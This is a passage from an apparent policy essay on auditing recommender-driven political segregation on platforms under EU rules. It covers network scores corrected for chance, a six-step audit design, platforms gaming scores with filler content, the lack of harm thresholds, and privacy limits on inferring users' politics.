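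Small samples can also inflate total correlation. Suppose 1,000 accounts each reach a random half of 100 participants. The total correlation calculated directly from this sample would be at least 993 bits, even though the accounts are unrelated. As with modularity, the auditor would have to subtract the score of shuffled data.

A ranking of platforms does not isolate the recommender's effect, because platforms attract different people. The footprint is best used as one part of a wider audit, to test for opposition between groups.

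### An audit in six steps

An auditor could combine these ideas with the network scores as follows:

1. Fix the topic, the population and the time window. "Political videos shown to adults in Austria in the eight weeks before the election" is specific enough. A regulator will also want reasons for each choice before it approves a request for data.
2. Record exposure and engagement separately. For each item, note whether the feed showed it, how long the user watched, what the user did with it, and whether the user had searched for it.
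3. Publish the network rules before the data arrives. These include the minimum viewing time, the definition of a link, the algorithms, the resolutions and the null model. Otherwise the auditor, or the company paying for the audit, could try several versions and report the most convenient one.
4. Report scores corrected for chance from several methods, next to the raw ones. Take the groups from outside the network where possible, for example from a survey of party support. Decide in advance what to conclude if the methods disagree. A cautious rule is to claim a difference between feeds only if every method gives it the same sign.
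5. Test for opposition with other evidence, such as survey answers about the other side, the tone of replies, or Build Up's labels.
6. Compare the results with those under another feed, ideally after assigning people to the feeds at random.

The last step needs care even where the other feed is the one Article 38 requires. Szymielewicz writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that these alternatives are either chronological or a list of what is trending, and that few people use them. This low use is why random assignment matters. Almost any personalised feed would also look divisive when compared with a trending list, as may have happened in the comparison with Spotify's popular podcasts. The alternative feed may still sort users, since TikTok's auditor found that the platform's version without profiling used location.

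Separate records of exposure and engagement make the comparison more informative. Suppose an auditor randomly assigns volunteers from two parties to the feeds and obtains these corrected scores:

| Network | Profiled feed | Feed without profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Items shown | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Items liked | 0.21 | 0.19 |

If the differences are larger than chance would explain, profiling increased the separation in what people saw by 0.07 but the separation in what they liked by only 0.02. Most of the gap in likes would exist with or without profiling. An auditor who used only one of these measures might have cleared the recommender based on likes, or blamed it for the whole divide based on the items shown.

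### What each kind of data can support

| Data | Conclusion it permits | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts, likes and replies | Visible users form clusters, and some of them are hostile to each other | What silent users do, and what anyone saw |
| Donated histories or feeds | The volunteers saw, or watched, different things | Whether other users resemble them, and what another feed would have shown |
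| Platform logs | Groups differ across the whole platform, and overlap falls at a particular stage between available, shown and clicked items | What the same users would have done under another feed |
| Experiments | The change of feed altered what the users in the trial saw or did | Effects that take years, or that appear only when everyone has the new feed |

Each row assumes that the auditor corrects for chance and has separate evidence of any opposition.

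Platforms may already hold the experimental data, because they constantly test changes by giving some users a different version. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for access to the results. An auditor could calculate the overlap among users in each arm of a past test without changing anyone's feed. Tests that reached 1% of users would have the limits of any small trial, but they would still support causal claims, which ordinary logs cannot. Asking for these results first seems a better use of an auditor's time than refining a score on observational data.

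### Lowering the score with filler

If a company's score will affect a regulator's decision, the company has a reason to improve it in the easiest way. Suppose two equally large groups each see ten political videos per person, and the groups have no videos in common. Bipartite modularity is 0.5. The platform then adds the same ten popular non-political clips to every feed. Half of what people see is now common to both groups, and modularity falls to 0.25, although neither group sees any more of the other's political videos. Subtracting a chance score doesn't correct for this, because with fixed groups the shuffled logs average about zero in both cases.

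Counting only items on the chosen topic excludes unrelated content such as cat videos. The platform could still lower the measured separation by showing everyone bland political items, such as reminders to vote, or by cutting politics until little remains to measure. An auditor should therefore also report how many political items each group saw, and repeat the calculation without the most widely shown ones. If the separation returns when a few items are removed, those items caused the apparent improvement.

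Publishing the rules in advance makes this kind of gaming easier, since the platform learns what to optimise. The auditor could instead lodge the full rules with the regulator before the window opens and publish them when it closes. That would stop the auditor from changing the rules after seeing the data and the platform from tuning its feed to them. Such precautions would matter more if platforms were taxed according to their polarization footprint, as Banim suggests, because companies would then have a direct financial interest in the choice of formula.

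A lower segregation score is not always an improvement, even when nobody has gamed it. A feed that showed everyone the same government broadcasts would have no segregation. Regulators should use the score to measure how a change to the feed affected segregation, not as a target.

### No agreed threshold for harm

Nobody has established how much segregation is too much. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues describe a wider dispute over what makes a risk "systemic". Some researchers oppose numerical thresholds because these could exclude useful kinds of evidence. Others fear that vague definitions give platforms and the Commission too much discretion and could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech.

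An auditor can avoid part of the problem by reporting differences instead of levels. The auditor can find that a feed adds 0.07 to the separation between two parties' supporters without knowing how much separation is right. The severity of that effect depends on its scale, scope and remediability. The 0.07 measures scale, and scope is the number of countries, languages and topics in which the same thing happens. To assess remediability, the auditor can check whether the added separation goes away after users switch feeds. The trial on X suggests that it may not go away quickly, because people keep following the accounts they have followed.

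These measures can show a difference without showing that it is harmful. If separation rises but surveys and replies show no more hostility, the case for intervention is weak unless a regulator has another reason, such as voters missing information they need. If separation and hostility both rise under the same randomly assigned feed, the case is much stronger. Deciding where between these two cases intervention becomes justified is a political judgement, and a regulator should make it openly and before seeing the scores.

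### Inferring people's politics

Measuring separation between political groups requires assigning users to those groups. EU data protection law treats political opinions as a special category of data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. An algorithm that sorts users by the political videos they watch can reveal those opinions even if the auditor never labels the clusters. It can also misclassify people, such as someone who watches a party's videos to mock them.

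The simplest remedy is to ask volunteers for their party and their consent, which also gives better labels. For a full platform log, the auditor can work in a secure environment, keep the groups only as long as the calculation requires, and publish scores only for large groups. However, small, closed communities are easy to miss with modularity, and a minimum size for publication would also hide the ones that are found.

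Security measures can also weaken an auditor's independence. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues describe virtual computing environments, where researchers analyse data that stays under the provider's control. If the platform is the provider, the auditor has to trust the company under audit to supply complete records. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that contracts may stop researchers from sharing the data, so nobody else could check the result. An auditor can rely less on the platform by asking some users to donate their viewing histories and comparing them with the platform's records for the same people.
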